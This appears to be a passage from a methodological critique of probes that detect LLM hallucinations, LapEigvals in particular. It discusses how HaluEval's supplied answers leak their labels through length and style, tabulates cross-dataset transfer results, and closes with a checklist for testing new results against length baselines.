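Most of the datasets that Binkowski and colleagues used have unequal classes. This doesn't shift AUROC on average, but it makes the estimate less precise, because precision is limited by the size of the smaller class. With 163 answers, the size of the TruthfulQA test set before exclusions, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.045 if the classes are equal and 0.07 if only 20 answers are correct. Controlling for length adds to the uncertainty by splitting the smaller class into bins.

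### Answers the model did not write

ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval, so when a study uses the dataset's supplied answers, a detector can succeed by recognising differences in style or length between the wrong answers and the reference answers.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report that a probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers that the model generated itself. Some of this drop may come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets rather than from the wording of the supplied answers. They also report that a comparison of texts alone reaches 0.98 on the supplied answers, but their formula uses the reference answer, which a detector would not have. The AUROC of 0.96 for answer length is better evidence that the text of the supplied answers reveals their labels.

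Binkowski and colleagues took only the questions from HaluEval and had their models write new answers, so the length baseline of 0.96 does not apply to the AUROC of 0.874 that LapEigvals achieved with Llama-3.1-8B. Khazem's HaluEval results use the dataset's own labels, as do those of Dahlem and colleagues. The HaluEval scores from these studies measure different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

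### Transfer to other datasets

A probe that has learned something general about errors should also work on questions from a new source. Binkowski and colleagues trained LapEigvals on each of their six datasets and tested it on all of them, using Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0 with 100 eigenvalues per head. Each row of the table is a training set and each column a test set:

| Trained on | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
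|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoQA** | 0.830 | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.629 |
| **HaluEval** | 0.685 | 0.873 | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.595 |
| **NQ-Open** | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.843 | 0.564 |
| **SQuADv2** | 0.673 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.625 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.773 | 0.889 | 0.522 |
| **TruthfulQA** | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.631 | 0.829 |

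Probes transfer well among four of the datasets. A probe trained on TriviaQA scores 0.818 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.827 for a probe trained on NQ-Open itself. Transfer to CoQA is weaker, and transfer to or from TruthfulQA mostly fails.

The paper's main text reports transfer as a percentage drop from the AUROC of a probe trained on the test dataset. This understates failures because chance is an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. On TruthfulQA, a probe trained on TruthfulQA scores 0.829 and one trained on TriviaQA scores 0.522, a drop of 37%. The margin above chance falls from 0.329 to 0.022, a drop of 93%.

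Averages over the transfers, leaving out the cases where the training and test datasets are the same, give this comparison with the other probes:

| Probe | 20 transfers without TruthfulQA | 10 transfers to or from TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| **AttnLogDet** | 0.694 | 0.610 |
| **AttnEigvals** | 0.707 | 0.626 |
| **LapEigvals** | 0.772 | 0.581 |

LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in all 20 transfers that did not involve TruthfulQA. Its average lead of 0.065 over AttnEigvals is larger than most of its leads when training and testing on the same dataset, so the advantage does not come from fitting one dataset more closely. It did worst on average in the 10 transfers involving TruthfulQA, although it was best in 2 of them.

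Binkowski and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's small size or unequal classes may explain why probes transfer poorly to and from it. Size could explain why probes trained on TruthfulQA fail elsewhere, but not why a probe trained on thousands of TriviaQA answers fails on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat confidently, so the errors may differ in kind from those in the other datasets.

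A probe that transfers well between datasets may still be measuring answer length. All six datasets share the same model, prompt, temperature and judge. If wrong answers tend to be longer in several of them, as *The Illusion of Progress* found for NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, a probe that measures length would also transfer between those datasets. Testing the transferred probes with length-controlled AUROC would show whether they detect anything beyond length.

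### How to check a new result

Most of these checks use data that a study of LapEigvals already has:

1. **Fit a length-only baseline.** Train a logistic regression on the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, with their logarithms. Then add the eigenvalues and report the gain. Report length-controlled AUROC as well, with the number of pairs in each bin.
2. **Check the labels.** Ask people to label a random sample of short and long answers without seeing the judge's labels or the detector's scores. Report results with refusals discarded and with refusals included.
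3. **Make every choice on separate data.** Set the test answers aside before choosing k, the layer, the direction of a score or the threshold. Compute the principal components without them too.
4. **Repeat the split.** Use at least five splits and keep all answers to the same question on the same side. Compare detectors on the same splits and report the differences between them.
5. **Test on an unseen dataset.** Apply the finished probe without retraining, preferably to answers from a different prompt and with labels from a different judge. Give the absolute AUROC next to that of the length-only baseline, trained and transferred in the same way.
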